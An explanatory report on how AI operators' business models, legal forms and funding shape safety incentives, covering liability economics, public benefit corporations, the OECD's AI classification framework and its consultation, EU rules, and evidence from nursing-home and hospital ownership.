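# Business Models and AI Safety: How For-Profit, Non-Profit and Public-Service Deployment Shape Incentives

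## Business models and the ways they can affect safety

The business model of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how its operator funds it and what the operator must achieve to keep going. One chatbot company sells advertising and another sells monthly subscriptions. A helpline may fund its chatbot through donations, and a tax office funds its fraud detector through taxes. The people who have to find this money also decide how long to test the system and when to switch it off. The need for money very likely affects those decisions, but how much is not obvious, partly because "business model" covers several things that can vary separately.

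### Legal form, revenue source and role

An operator's legal form is the kind of body it is in law, such as a corporation, a charity or a government agency. Its revenue source is where its money comes from. The two do not always match, although people tend to assume that a non-profit must depend on donations. AAA, the American motoring association, is a non-profit that funds itself by selling roadside assistance, and Civica is a non-profit that makes generic drugs. Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, call such bodies non-profit enterprises, and they include companies that a non-profit controls, such as the brewer Carlsberg. Conversely, a for-profit software firm whose only customers are ministries is funded by taxes. Even the OECD's list of business models, which many assessors start from, mixes legal forms with revenue sources.

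An AI system also involves a developer, who builds the system or the model inside it, and a deployer, who uses it on people. The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes a "provider" from a "deployer". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, either can be a company, a public authority or some other body, and a provider can charge for the system or give it away. A ministry that commissions a system and runs it under its own name counts as the provider even if a contractor wrote all the code.

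| Deployer | Developer | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The same company | A firm offers the public a chatbot that it trained | Subscribers or advertisers |
| Company | Another company | A bank answers customers with a licensed model | The bank's customers pay the bank, which pays the developer |
| Charity | Company | A helpline answers messages with a company's model | Donors pay the charity, which pays the developer |
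| Ministry | Company | A benefits office screens claims with a vendor's tool | Taxpayers pay the ministry, which pays the vendor |
| Agency | The same agency | A tax authority scores returns with a model of its own | Taxpayers |

In the helpline's case, the business models of both the charity that deploys the AI and the company that trained it can affect a single conversation. A caller who knows that the deployer is a charity still knows little about the pressures on the company.

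### What the people in charge owe, and to whom

A non-profit may earn a surplus but must spend it on the organisation's purposes rather than pay it out to owners, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this rule makes non-profits useful where customers cannot judge what they are buying. A patient in an emergency, for example, cannot compare hospitals and has some reason to prefer one with no shareholders to enrich. Hwang and Lund doubt that this fully explains the role of non-profits, since they also control firms that make beer and furniture, which anyone can judge. They suggest that a shared purpose partly replaces the supervision that shareholders provide elsewhere. Users of an AI system are probably more like the patient than like someone buying beer, so Hansmann's argument applies to them reasonably well.

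The non-profit form has drawbacks. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) point out in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that a non-profit cannot sell shares, which is a severe handicap in an industry that needs a lot of capital. A non-profit's board also usually picks its own successors, and there are no shareholders to vote the directors out or sue them.

Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the benefit of the company, its shareholders or a charity's purpose. According to the official guidance *The essential trustee*, charity trustees in England and Wales must do what they decide will best serve their charity's purposes. Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, may consider employees or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders financially. In practice, this leaves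 directors plenty of room, because courts rarely second-guess business judgments and a cautious board can nearly always describe caution as good for the company in the long run. McDonnell and Rozenshtein attribute much of the pressure towards profit to custom and incentives as well as law.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors, under the Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC. The directors' duty is hard to enforce from outside because only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its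 public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders.

The first Delaware ruling on what this duty requires came on July 29, 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash and accepted a rescue that could raise two investors' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that a committee of the board had not looked hard enough for a better offer. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that PBC directors do not have this single aim, and it dismissed the suit. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a PBC director is protected if the decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound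 judgment would approve it.

PBC status gives directors more freedom to act for safety but does little to determine whether they will. A PBC board would now be in a stronger legal position if it rejected a high bid on safety grounds, but also if it considered safety and accepted the bid. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, adds that MPower's committee won because the plaintiffs never alleged that it had failed to balance competing interests, not because the record showed that it had balanced them. Since 2020, a company has also been able to adopt or drop PBC status without a supermajority shareholder vote.

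### Four channels from money to safety

Business models can affect safety by influencing what the operator optimises the system for, how much time and money go into testing, how much of any harm the operator pays for, and who has both the power and the information to stop a deployment.

Business models can first affect safety during optimisation, when developers train a model towards a numerical target and then adjust the product to improve the figures the business tracks. A company funded by advertising is likely to track engagement, meaning how often and how long people use the product, while one with a government contract may track cases closed per day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, notes that training targets capture only part of what developers intend. It cites a study in which researchers tuned language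 models to sound warm. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the others on standard tests. The study was not about business models, but customers like warmth, and a company could add it in good faith and see nothing wrong in its test results.

Testing takes staff, computing power and time, and an unreleased product earns nothing. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and that good tests of hacking ability are becoming too expensive to build. These are testers' own accounts, and testers naturally want more access, but the complaint is specific enough to take seriously.

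Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) gives the standard example of a polluter who counts the costs of production but not the neighbours' medical bills, and so produces too much. Research, including safety research, has benefits that spill over to others, so firms do too little of it. Bargaining between the parties can sometimes solve the problem, but only if rights are clear, negotiation costs are low and both sides know the facts. Most people whom an AI system will harm next year do not know that they will be harmed, which makes bargaining difficult.

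The usual remedy is liability, which makes whoever causes the harm pay for it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this can fail. Let *x* be what an operator spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. An operator whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose at most *y*, so if it simply maximises its expected wealth, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead and takes too little care. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

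Stopping a deployment takes both authority and knowledge, which different parties often hold. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this private. A benefits office can cancel a vendor's tool but may have no way to know that it should. The vendor's engineers may have seen the fault, but reporting it could lose the vendor the contract. On authority, McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider who appoints the board more important than any statement of purpose. They point to foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark and generally do as well financially as ordinary firms, often at somewhat lower risk. There is less evidence that such companies also do less harm to the public.

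### A worked example

A hypothetical company is ready to release a model. Another round of testing would delay the release at a cost of $50 million. It would also cut the chance that the model causes $10 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth $100 million to society on average, twice what the test costs. But if the company has only $3 billion to lose, it would bear only 30% of the harm. The test is then worth $30 million to the company, less than it costs, so the company does not run it.

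| What changes | Cost of delay to the company | Loss it would bear | Value of the test to it | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | $50m | $3bn | $30m | No |
| It must pay for 60% of the harm | $50m | $6bn | $60m | Yes |
| An accident would also cost it $2.5bn in lost custom | $50m | $5.5bn | $55m | Yes |
| A rival is about to launch | $120m | $3bn | $30m | No |
| A rival is about to launch, and it must pay for all the harm | $120m | $10bn | $100m | No |
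| All its rivals must run the same test | $20m | $3bn | $30m | Yes |

If a delay costs 50 million, the company tests once it bears more than half of the harm. Higher damages will not increase its share if it has only 3 billion, because it would lose the same amount from an award of 20 billion as from one of 3 billion. Compulsory insurance might lead it to test, since an insurer liable for the rest would charge more for an untested model. Shavell cautions that the insurer must be able to observe how much care the company takes; otherwise, cover can make the company more careless. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a narrow mandate covering catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer. He works for a company in the AI insurance business, although it did not fund the research.

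The type of liability also affects whether the company tests. So far the company has paid for any accident, even if it was careful. Suppose instead that it owes nothing if it ran the test. Skipping the test now means a 2% chance of losing 3 billion, or 60 million on average. Testing costs 50 million and removes that risk, so the company tests, even though its assets are the same. Shavell proves a general version of this result, but it requires courts that can tell adequate testing from inadequate, and for AI that standard is unsettled.

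Reputation works like extra liability if the public can trace the harm to the company. It deters carelessness most when the victims are the company's own customers, who can leave, because harm to strangers affects sales less. Trout also considers an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which one careless firm would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including careful firms.

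Competition raises the cost of delay. Of the $120 million that delay costs a company when a rival is about to launch, $70 million might be sales that go to the rival. Society loses little when a sale moves from one firm to another, but the company counts the full amount as a loss, and in the table it releases without testing even when it would have to pay for all of the harm. A rule that binds every competitor removes most of that cost. Formal models of competition among developers extend the same problem to more players and more moves.

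The probabilities are the least reliable figures in the example. Nobody can measure a 2% chance of disaster from a new model, and a company keen to release can persuade itself that the true risk is 0.4% and that testing would only reduce it to 0.2%. Under those estimates, the test is worth 20 million even to society, so skipping it looks responsible.

Bengio and colleagues make the general case without such numbers, listing market failures as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, unequal information and weak institutions. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. Firms that delay a release for more testing risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Several leading developers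 have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over time. It is also unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. The general case is a judgment about incentives, drawn from a wide literature, and it does not measure how much safety the market loses. Governments that regard AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice between speed and caution.

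### The same sum for a charity or an agency

A charity that deploys a chatbot works on a smaller scale, so the figures here are a thousandth of the earlier ones. The test costs 50,000 dollars and halves a 2% chance of 10 million dollars of harm, so it prevents an expected 100,000 dollars of harm. If the people at risk are the ones the charity exists to serve, its trustees should count all of that harm, regardless of how much a court could make the charity pay. They may still not run the test. If the charity has only 40,000 dollars uncommitted, it cannot afford the test, and no investor will advance the difference against future profits. Even if it has enough money, the trustees have to consider other uses for it. If 50,000 dollars of counselling would bring the charity's clients benefits worth 150,000 dollars, the trustees' duty to the charity's purposes favours the counselling.

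A government agency seldom has a rival about to launch, so it should lose little by waiting. But if ministers have already counted on savings from the system in this year's budget, each month of testing creates a shortfall. People harmed by the system cannot switch to another provider, and the treasury may pay any compensation rather than the agency. The agency's accounts then show the 50,000 spent on the test but not the 100,000 saved, unless a minister, an auditor or a court holds it accountable for the harm.

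## How the OECD and other risk frameworks count the business model

To assess which of these pressures affect an AI system, an assessor can start by finding out where its operator gets its money. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, includes this question in its framework for classifying AI systems. The OECD (2021) marked the business model as "optional" in the draft it opened to public comment in May 2021, but the OECD (2022) listed it among the basic criteria in the final version, published nine months later. Other AI laws and standards mostly start from what a system does and consider the operator's revenue or legal form only at particular points.

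### From optional to basic

The framework is a structured questionnaire for policymakers, regulators and others who need to compare systems as different as a virtual assistant and a self-driving car. More than 60 experts from governments, universities, companies and civil society worked on it. The final version has five dimensions, which cover the people a system affects, the economic setting in which it operates, its data, its model and its tasks. The business model belongs to the economic setting, along with the industrial sector and whether a failure would disrupt essential services.

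The question nearly disappeared early on. *OECD Classification Framework* (2021), a set of notes on a trial of the framework, describes how testers turned it into a survey and had 38 paid online workers classify three systems each. The testers left out the item on for-profit or non-profit use because it had no instructions, its scope was unclear and it seemed to overlap with other items. The May 2021 draft gave assessors a list of six answers to choose from:

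- for-profit use with a subscription fee model
- for-profit use with an advertising model
- for-profit use with another model
- non-profit use outside the public sector, through voluntary donations or community models
- public service
- other

The final version has the same list and nearly the same one-sentence reason for asking, that an operator's business model can help show what the system is optimising for. The OECD's example is a service that is funded by advertising and therefore maximises engagement. This reason is sensible but narrow, because it does not cover how much the operator spends on testing, how much of any harm it pays for, or who can stop the system. For most other criteria, the OECD also names the relevant principle from its 2019 AI principles, such as safety or accountability, but it names none for the business model.

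The OECD's (2021) consultation slides describe the optional criteria as ones that "may be difficult to answer", so the label did not mean that they were unimportant. The experts were considering a short core framework for general readers and a longer, more technical one for specialists. If difficulty was the test, the business model was an odd choice for the optional group, since it is usually much easier to find out who pays for a product than whether its training data are representative. The draft's section on a system's context also listed effects on critical services, effects on well-being and technical maturity as optional.

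In the final framework, the OECD dropped the word "optional" and put curly brackets around criteria for which objective and consistent information may be hard to find. Of the four context criteria that had been optional, only technical maturity has brackets.

### The arguments in the consultation

The OECD asked commenters whether it should separate core from optional criteria and, if so, which criteria belonged in each group. The clearest support for the business model question came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research group in Washington. *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021) lists the business model among the criteria that must not be optional. EPIC expected assessors with many systems to review and little time to skip optional criteria. It also thought that calling criteria optional would signal to companies that they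 were less important. Assessors would often stand to profit from the system, and an optional question would let them leave out awkward information without lying.

EPIC argued for compulsory questions in general and gave no reason specific to the business model. Its list included criteria that the draft had not marked as optional, such as the system's business function and its users. EPIC proposed that assessors answer every question and that published reports show the most important answers first.

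Making every question compulsory burdens the people who complete the form, which EPIC partly acknowledged when it called the estimated completion time of 15 to 20 minutes unrealistic. The early testers had found that people gave up on this framework much more often than on a simpler one with two dimensions. In June 2021 the OECD received more than 850 responses to its online survey, but only 151 were complete classifications of one of its example systems. The business model question adds little to the burden, because an assessor can usually answer it from a price list or a set of accounts, while the questions about data and models may require a conversation with the developer.

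Tolan, Hupont and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, commenting in a personal capacity, objected to how the OECD sorted its criteria. *Comments to OECD framework for the classification of AI systems* argued that a framework meant to show policymakers what matters should not demote a criterion because it is hard to assess. Its main example was data quality. A system trained mostly on data from a majority group may work badly for minorities, even if the data are hard to check. The paper made the same point about well-being but did not mention the business model. Its objection only indirectly supports including the business model, because ease of assessment was a poor reason for making that criterion optional.

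Bioni, Aguiar and colleagues (2021), in *Data Privacy Brasil Research Association Response to the Public Consultation*, wanted the OECD to sort by risk, so that the core criteria would be those that show how seriously a system could violate people's rights. Under a heading that covered three context criteria (affected groups, the ability to opt out and the business model), they argued that children and other vulnerable groups need more protection and that a violation is worse when nobody can escape it, but they offered no argument for the business model. To be a core criterion under their test, the business model would need evidence that it helps to predict harm, and the other comments discussed here supplied none. They also asked the OECD to replace the word "optional", because readers might take it to mean disposable.

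The standards arm of IEEE, a professional association of engineers, accepted a hierarchy of criteria. In *Public consultation*, Little asked that the hierarchy not be arbitrary and urged the OECD to make well-being a core criterion. She proposed scoring each criterion for its risks and rewards in a given context, then making it compulsory or optional there. An assessor might then have to state the business model of a chatbot that competes for people's attention, but could skip it for a system that finds icebergs in satellite images, one of the OECD's test cases. This seems the most reasonable of the proposals, although someone would have to do the scoring, and companies would lobby over the results.

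### Why the status changed

The OECD did not explain the change in either the final framework or its page of consultation comments. On that page, it credits the feedback with "significant revisions and improvements" but does not link any revision to a commenter. After EPIC asked for the business model to be compulsory, the OECD removed the label marking it as optional. The timing suggests that EPIC's request influenced the change but falls well short of showing that it did.

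The influence of another commenter, the software trade association BSA, is easier to trace. BSA (2021) asked for a criterion on whether a developer supplies the same model to every customer, lets customers adapt it, or builds one for a single customer. The final framework includes a criterion in almost those terms and cites a BSA paper that makes the same distinction. There is no comparable evidence linking the business model question to a comment.

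The online survey offers another possible explanation. The OECD says it bracketed criteria that respondents answered inconsistently, on the assumption that answering them took detailed knowledge of the system. Respondents agreed on the business model 76% of the time on average. Agreement was good for a credit-scoring system, a voice assistant, a shopping recommender and the iceberg detector, but poor for a tool that predicts drug interactions, one that rates the quality of face images, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The business model was probably harder to guess for tools without obvious customers.

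| Criterion | Possible answers in the survey | Average consistency | Uncertain or blank | Brackets in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | 2 | 76% | 22% | No |
| Ability to opt out or contest | 2 | 78% | 25% | No |
| Generative or discriminative model | 2 | 80% | 31% | Yes |
| Technical maturity | 3 | 68% | 7% | Yes |
| Level of autonomy | 3 | 56% | 10% | No |

A figure of 76% is less impressive than it looks, because the more common of two possible answers always gets at least half. The figures also do not match the brackets well. Respondents agreed less about autonomy than about technical maturity, yet only maturity has brackets. The experts must also have used their own judgment, and they did not publish their reasons for placing the business model among the basic criteria.

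### Classifying a credit-scoring system

One of the OECD's worked examples is a system that scores loan applicants. Bank employees without special training use it, and applicants cannot opt out. Its mistakes can affect equality, property and economic rights. It operates across the financial sector, serves a critical function and has low autonomy, meaning that a person must agree before it acts. The OECD classifies its business model as "For-profit use – other model".

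The answer helps an assessor see whose gains and losses the system is likely to reflect. Suppose that a lender gains *G* if a borrower repays and loses *L* if the borrower defaults, and that the system estimates the probability of default as *p*. On average, the lender gains more than it loses if *(1 − p)G* is greater than *pL*, so it should lend whenever *p* is below *G/(G + L)*. In the hypothetical cases below, three lenders use the same model and data.

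| Lender | OECD category | Gain if repaid | Loss on default | Highest default risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that keeps its loans | For-profit, other | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% |
| Charity that also counts $1,000 of benefit to the borrower | Non-profit | $2,000 | $5,000 | 29% |
| Broker that sells its loans on for a $200 fee | For-profit, other | $200 | None, and it keeps the fee | Whatever the buyer will take |

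An applicant with a 20% risk of default gets a loan from the charity but not from the bank. A technical test of the model would not reveal this difference, because the scores are equally accurate for both lenders and only the cut-off differs. An assessor who knows that the operator is a bank has a reason to ask how it set the cut-off and whether it gave any weight to the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

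The bank and the broker have different incentives, but both count as "for-profit, other", as do most firms that sell to other businesses. From a borrower's point of view, the bank has reason to be too cautious and the broker too generous, since the broker gets its fee even if the borrower later loses a home. The six categories separate advertising from subscriptions, which suits consumer internet services, but they do little to distinguish one lender, insurer or software supplier from another.

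The question also concerns only the operator. Many banks buy their scoring systems, and a vendor that charges for each score has its own reasons to correct a fault or keep quiet about it. A bracketed criterion covers whether a third party manages the model, but none covers how that party earns money.

Two other examples show how easily the categories are confused. In the 2021 draft, the OECD classed AlphaGo Zero as a non-profit use, although its developer, DeepMind, belonged to Google's parent company. The OECD changed this to "non-profit or for profit" in the final version. The first answer described the use fairly well, because AlphaGo Zero was a research project that earned nothing from its users, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a description of the company. The final version classes GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, as for-profit use, for example in business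 intelligence, or non-profit use, for example in research and journalism. These are things that customers might do with the model, and they do not show how OpenAI itself made money from it. The OECD acknowledges that the framework works better for specific applications than for general systems.

### Governance and dishonest answers

The framework does not cover how a company or institution governs itself or what an operator does to reduce risk, so assessors have to use the business model answer as a proxy for both. Two banks could give identical answers even if one had a risk officer with the power to suspend the scoring system and the other left it to the sales department. A public benefit corporation and an ordinary company also fall into the same category if they charge for their products in the same way. The OECD described governance and risk reduction as the subject of related work,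 so it limited the framework's scope deliberately.

Providers can also mislead with accurate answers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, tried this in its *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems*. It filled in the survey as if it were a political consultancy using GPT-3 to write personalised Facebook posts, for example to persuade supporters of one party not to vote. FLI concluded that dangerous systems could easily come out as low risk and that a provider could game the form without explicitly lying.

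The business model question would not have identified this consultancy as a risk. Its clients pay fees, so it could truthfully choose "for-profit, other", the same answer as the bank. A campaign group funded by donations could do the same work and choose "non-profit". FLI proposed a separate criterion on emotional manipulation, with defined ways to measure it, which would address the harm directly. EPIC preferred to have outside auditors or privacy experts take part in the assessment or review it afterwards. Auditors could verify the business model fairly easily, since accounts and charity registers are often public, but an operator's claims about well-being are much harder to test.

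The OECD's draft also included a trial method for turning answers into a risk rating. Some characteristics, such as performing a critical function, ruled out the lowest risk level on their own, but no business model did, and assessors had to judge most business models case by case. The OECD dropped this method from the final version, which lists three typical criteria for rating risk: how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, and how much choice they have. The framework therefore treats the business model as a basic part of describing a system but gives it no fixed role in rating the system's risk.

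### The European Union's laws

The European Union's AI Act bases most of its duties on what the provider intends a system to be used for. It bans a few practices and treats a longer list of uses as high-risk, including credit scoring and uses in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The bank, the charity and the broker would all have to meet the same requirements for credit scoring, and a lender that became a non-profit would not be exempt.

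Legal form does matter for some of the Act's duties. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess the effects of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment covers who will be affected, what harm they may suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. It need not cover how the deployer earns its money. Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. These extra duties make sense because people cannot switch to another benefits office. But lenders that use AI for credit scoring must also carry out the rights assessment, as must insurers that use it to price life and health cover. Lawmakers judged those uses serious enough to require an assessment whoever the deployer was.

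The ban on social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, changed in a similar way. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities and those acting for them. The final Act also covers private companies, presumably because the harm is much the same whether a ministry or a company does the rating.

A company that breaks the rules faces fines linked to its turnover, but each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined. A public body can therefore have more duties than a company but face lighter penalties for neglecting them. Exempting agencies makes some sense, because a fine would mostly move public money from one budget to another. But it leaves most enforcement to courts, auditors and ministers.

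Revenue counts directly in one part of the Act. Developers who release AI components under free and open-source licences are exempt from some requirements, but an explanatory recital limits this to components they do not monetise. Developers can lose the exemption by charging a price, selling related technical support, or using personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. This is close to a business model test, and a fairly careful one, because it covers ways of earning money from a product that appears to be free.

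The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closer to the OECD's concern about engagement. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess at least once a year whether their services create serious risks, including risks to elections, children and mental well-being. They must consider how their advertising systems affect those risks, along with their recommendation systems, content moderation, terms of service and use of data. The law lists changing the advertising system as one remedy for the problems they find.

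These duties apply to services with large enough audiences, however they are funded. In 2023 the Commission applied them to Facebook and YouTube, and also to Wikipedia, which a non-profit runs on donations without advertising. Wikipedia must assess its risks but has no advertising system to examine. Under these rules, a service is not presumed harmful just because it carries advertisements, but it must examine the systems through which its advertising could do harm. The rules address subscriptions less directly. A service that keeps people hooked so that they will renew must examine its recommendation systems, but no item on the list refers to renewals. The duties cover an AI chatbot only if it counts as a large platform or search engine or is part of one.

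### Voluntary standards and a company index

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. One part, "Map", covers the context an organisation should understand before it measures risk. The organisation documents its mission and its goals for the technology, and defines the system's business value or business use. It should be able to use this and other information to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

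These open-ended questions can bring out more than six fixed categories can. The bank would describe interest on loans that it keeps, and the broker would describe fees on loans that it sells, so their answers would record the difference between them. A charity could answer the question about mission as readily as a company could. A firm that listed "longer sessions" as the business value of its chatbot would also give its own risk staff a reason to look into compulsive use. But nobody has to publish the answers, and an answer as vague as "delighting our customers" is enough to fill in the section. Free text is also hard to compare across hundreds of systems, and making such comparisons possible was the main purpose of the OECD's framework.

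FLI, which had criticised the OECD's survey, later published an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades leading AI companies instead of individual systems. The 2025 editions included the company's structure and mandate among the indicators for governance and accountability. Reviewers can therefore consider questions missing from the OECD's framework, such as whether a company has a legal commitment to put safety ahead of profit and whether anyone can enforce it. The index has no separate indicator for the source of a company's revenue, so a company could move from subscriptions to advertising and keep the same mark for structure.

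A good mark for structure is also limited evidence of how a company behaves, because directors of a public benefit corporation are free to choose caution but don't have to. The index partly addresses this by grading other things, including risk assessments and safety frameworks, so a company with an admirable charter but poor testing should not do well overall. FLI campaigns for stricter AI regulation, which is relevant when interpreting the index, although the panel's grades and supporting evidence are public.

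In 2026 the OECD published guidance for companies on due diligence for responsible AI. Due diligence here means that a company continually looks for harms it may cause or contribute to, tries to prevent or reduce them, checks whether its efforts have worked, reports on them and helps to repair any damage. The guidance builds on the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which apply to private, state-owned and mixed companies alike.

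This approach can treat the business model as a cause of harm. If a company's pricing or sales targets push its staff to release systems too early, the company would have reason to change that pricing or those targets to prevent the harm, and labelling itself "for-profit, other" would not be enough. But companies follow the guidance voluntarily. Governments that have signed up to the guidelines run contact points where people can complain about a company, and these mostly offer mediation. The guidance is also written for enterprises, so a benefits office that runs its own model would need other guidance.

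### The case for leaving the business model out

Anyone designing a new risk framework could reasonably leave out the business model, partly because it is a proxy. An assessor worried that a company trains its chatbot to keep people talking could ask whether the developers use session length as a target. They may or may not do so, whether or not the company has advertisements. The lenders show the same weakness, since two of them share a category but have opposite incentives.

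Asking a company directly what it optimises for is better than inferring it from the business model, if the assessor can trust the answer. Often only the company's staff know, and outsiders have to take their word for it. Anyone can see whether a product carries advertisements. An easily observed proxy like this can be useful when the company's aim is hidden, provided the two are connected.

Business models also change. A company can quickly add advertising to a subscription service without altering the underlying AI model, which would make a classification from launch out of date. The OECD accepts that a system's classification may change, but its examples are new data, wider deployment and greater capability, not a new source of revenue. EPIC asked for guidance on when operators should repeat an assessment. A change in how the operator earns money would be a sensible time to do so, but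 a regulator would need a record of the earlier business model to notice the change.

The most serious objection to ranking AI systems by business model is that harm depends on use. A donation-funded chatbot that answers suicidal callers is more dangerous than an advertising-funded one that suggests recipes, but a regulator that ranked them by business model would inspect the recipe chatbot first. The label "public service" can also reassure people when it should not, since government agencies have run some of the most damaging automated systems on record. The AI Act's reliance on intended use is the better rule for deciding which systems need the most scrutiny.

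These objections are stronger against using the business model to score a system than against recording it. How a system is used largely determines how bad an accident could be. The operator's incentives affect how much it spends on preventing accidents, and so how likely they are. Two hospitals could use the same diagnostic tool on similar patients, with the same possible harm, and still differ in how many staff they pay to check its results. It therefore makes sense to ask about both the use and the business model. But asking about the business model is useful only if operators with different business models take different amounts of care, and neither the OECD's framework nor the consultation comments discussed here measure whether they do.

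## Nursing homes and hospitals: the measured effect of ownership on safety

There are too few comparable AI operators to test whether some business models lead operators to take more care than others, but there are plenty of nursing homes and hospitals. Companies, charities and public bodies all run them, offer much the same service and record deaths. Researchers have found somewhat worse care on average in for-profit nursing homes, and a smaller and less consistent gap between for-profit and other hospitals. One of the strongest studies compares two kinds of for-profit owner and finds that deaths rise by 11% under one of them.

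### Why a non-profit might cheat less

Henry Hansmann argued that non-profits suit buyers who cannot judge quality. His argument is known as contract failure, because a contract does little for buyers who cannot check what they received. A family visiting a nursing home on a Sunday afternoon, for example, may see only an hour of its care. The owner of a for-profit home can keep the money saved by cutting the night shift, but the head of a non-profit cannot.

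Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modelled this in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder is paid first and chooses the quality afterwards. Each further improvement in quality costs more than the last. The founder also suffers a personal loss, *g*, through guilt or a damaged reputation, for each unit of quality withheld. A for-profit founder keeps cutting quality until the next cut would save no more than *g*. A non-profit founder can enjoy the surplus only as perks, such as better offices or shorter hours, which are worth a fraction *d* of the same amount in cash. If *g* is $10 and *d* is one half, the for-profit founder makes every cut that saves more than $10, but the non-profit founder makes only those that save more than $20. Quality is therefore higher at the non-profit, even though both founders are equally selfish.

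The argument assumes that the founder cannot later convert the firm and keep the surplus. It also implies that very profitable firms are unlikely to be non-profits, because a founder who could collect a lot of money gives up too much by accepting perks instead. Reputation, certification and competition can also protect buyers. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended the model to repeated dealings and found that founders prefer for-profit status when they can sustain a reputation for quality.

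Hansmann himself wrote in 1981 that contract failure is much weaker for non-profits that depend on fees, such as nursing homes, than for those that depend on donations. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory*, a 2026 law journal article, argues further that poor quality saves effort as well as money, so a manager who cannot take the money can still cheat on quality to work less. Glaeser and Shleifer's model leaves this out, because it counts leisure as a perk but treats the cost of quality purely as money. The objection is a good reason not to trust an organisation merely because it is a non-profit, but whether non-profits provide better care on average is an empirical question.

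### When a contractor cuts too much

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. Their answer depends on who decides what the contract leaves open.

The government and a manager first agree on a basic service and a price. The manager then puts effort *e* into finding ways to cut costs, which save *c(e)* but reduce quality by *b(e)*, and effort *i* into finding improvements, worth *β(i)* after their running costs. None of these changes breaches the contract, because nobody could list them all in advance. A contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without asking. To earn anything from an improvement, the contractor must persuade the government to pay for it, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for both kinds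 of change. The employee also has a weaker hand, since the government could hire someone else to carry out part of the idea. If *λ* is the share of an idea's value that depends on the employee staying, the three parties want to maximise different sums:

- society: *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*
- the contractor: *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*
- the public employee: *½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*

The contractor's payoff does not include the lost quality, *b(e)*, so the contractor puts too much effort into cutting costs. The employee takes lost quality into account but receives so little of any gain that they put too little into both kinds of effort. In the hypothetical nursing home below, each idea takes $20,000 worth of effort to develop and *λ* is one half, so the employee receives a quarter of an idea's net value.

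| Idea | Saving or improvement | Lost quality | Value to society after effort | Contractor receives | Employee receives | Who develops it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace trained staff with cheaper staff | $100,000 | $90,000 | −$10,000 | $100,000 | $2,500 | Contractor only |
| Reduce heating waste | $60,000 | None | $40,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | Contractor only |
| Prevent more falls | $60,000 | None | $40,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | Contractor only |

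The contractor develops two good ideas and one bad one, and the employee develops none. In the general model, the contractor always has lower costs, but quality can be higher or lower. The case for public provision is strongest when cost-cutting badly damages quality and there is little room for improvement. The case for a contractor is strongest under the opposite conditions. Hart and colleagues thought that refuse collection suited contractors but high-security prisons did not. They thought weapons also suited contractors, because a government can write performance tests into the contract.

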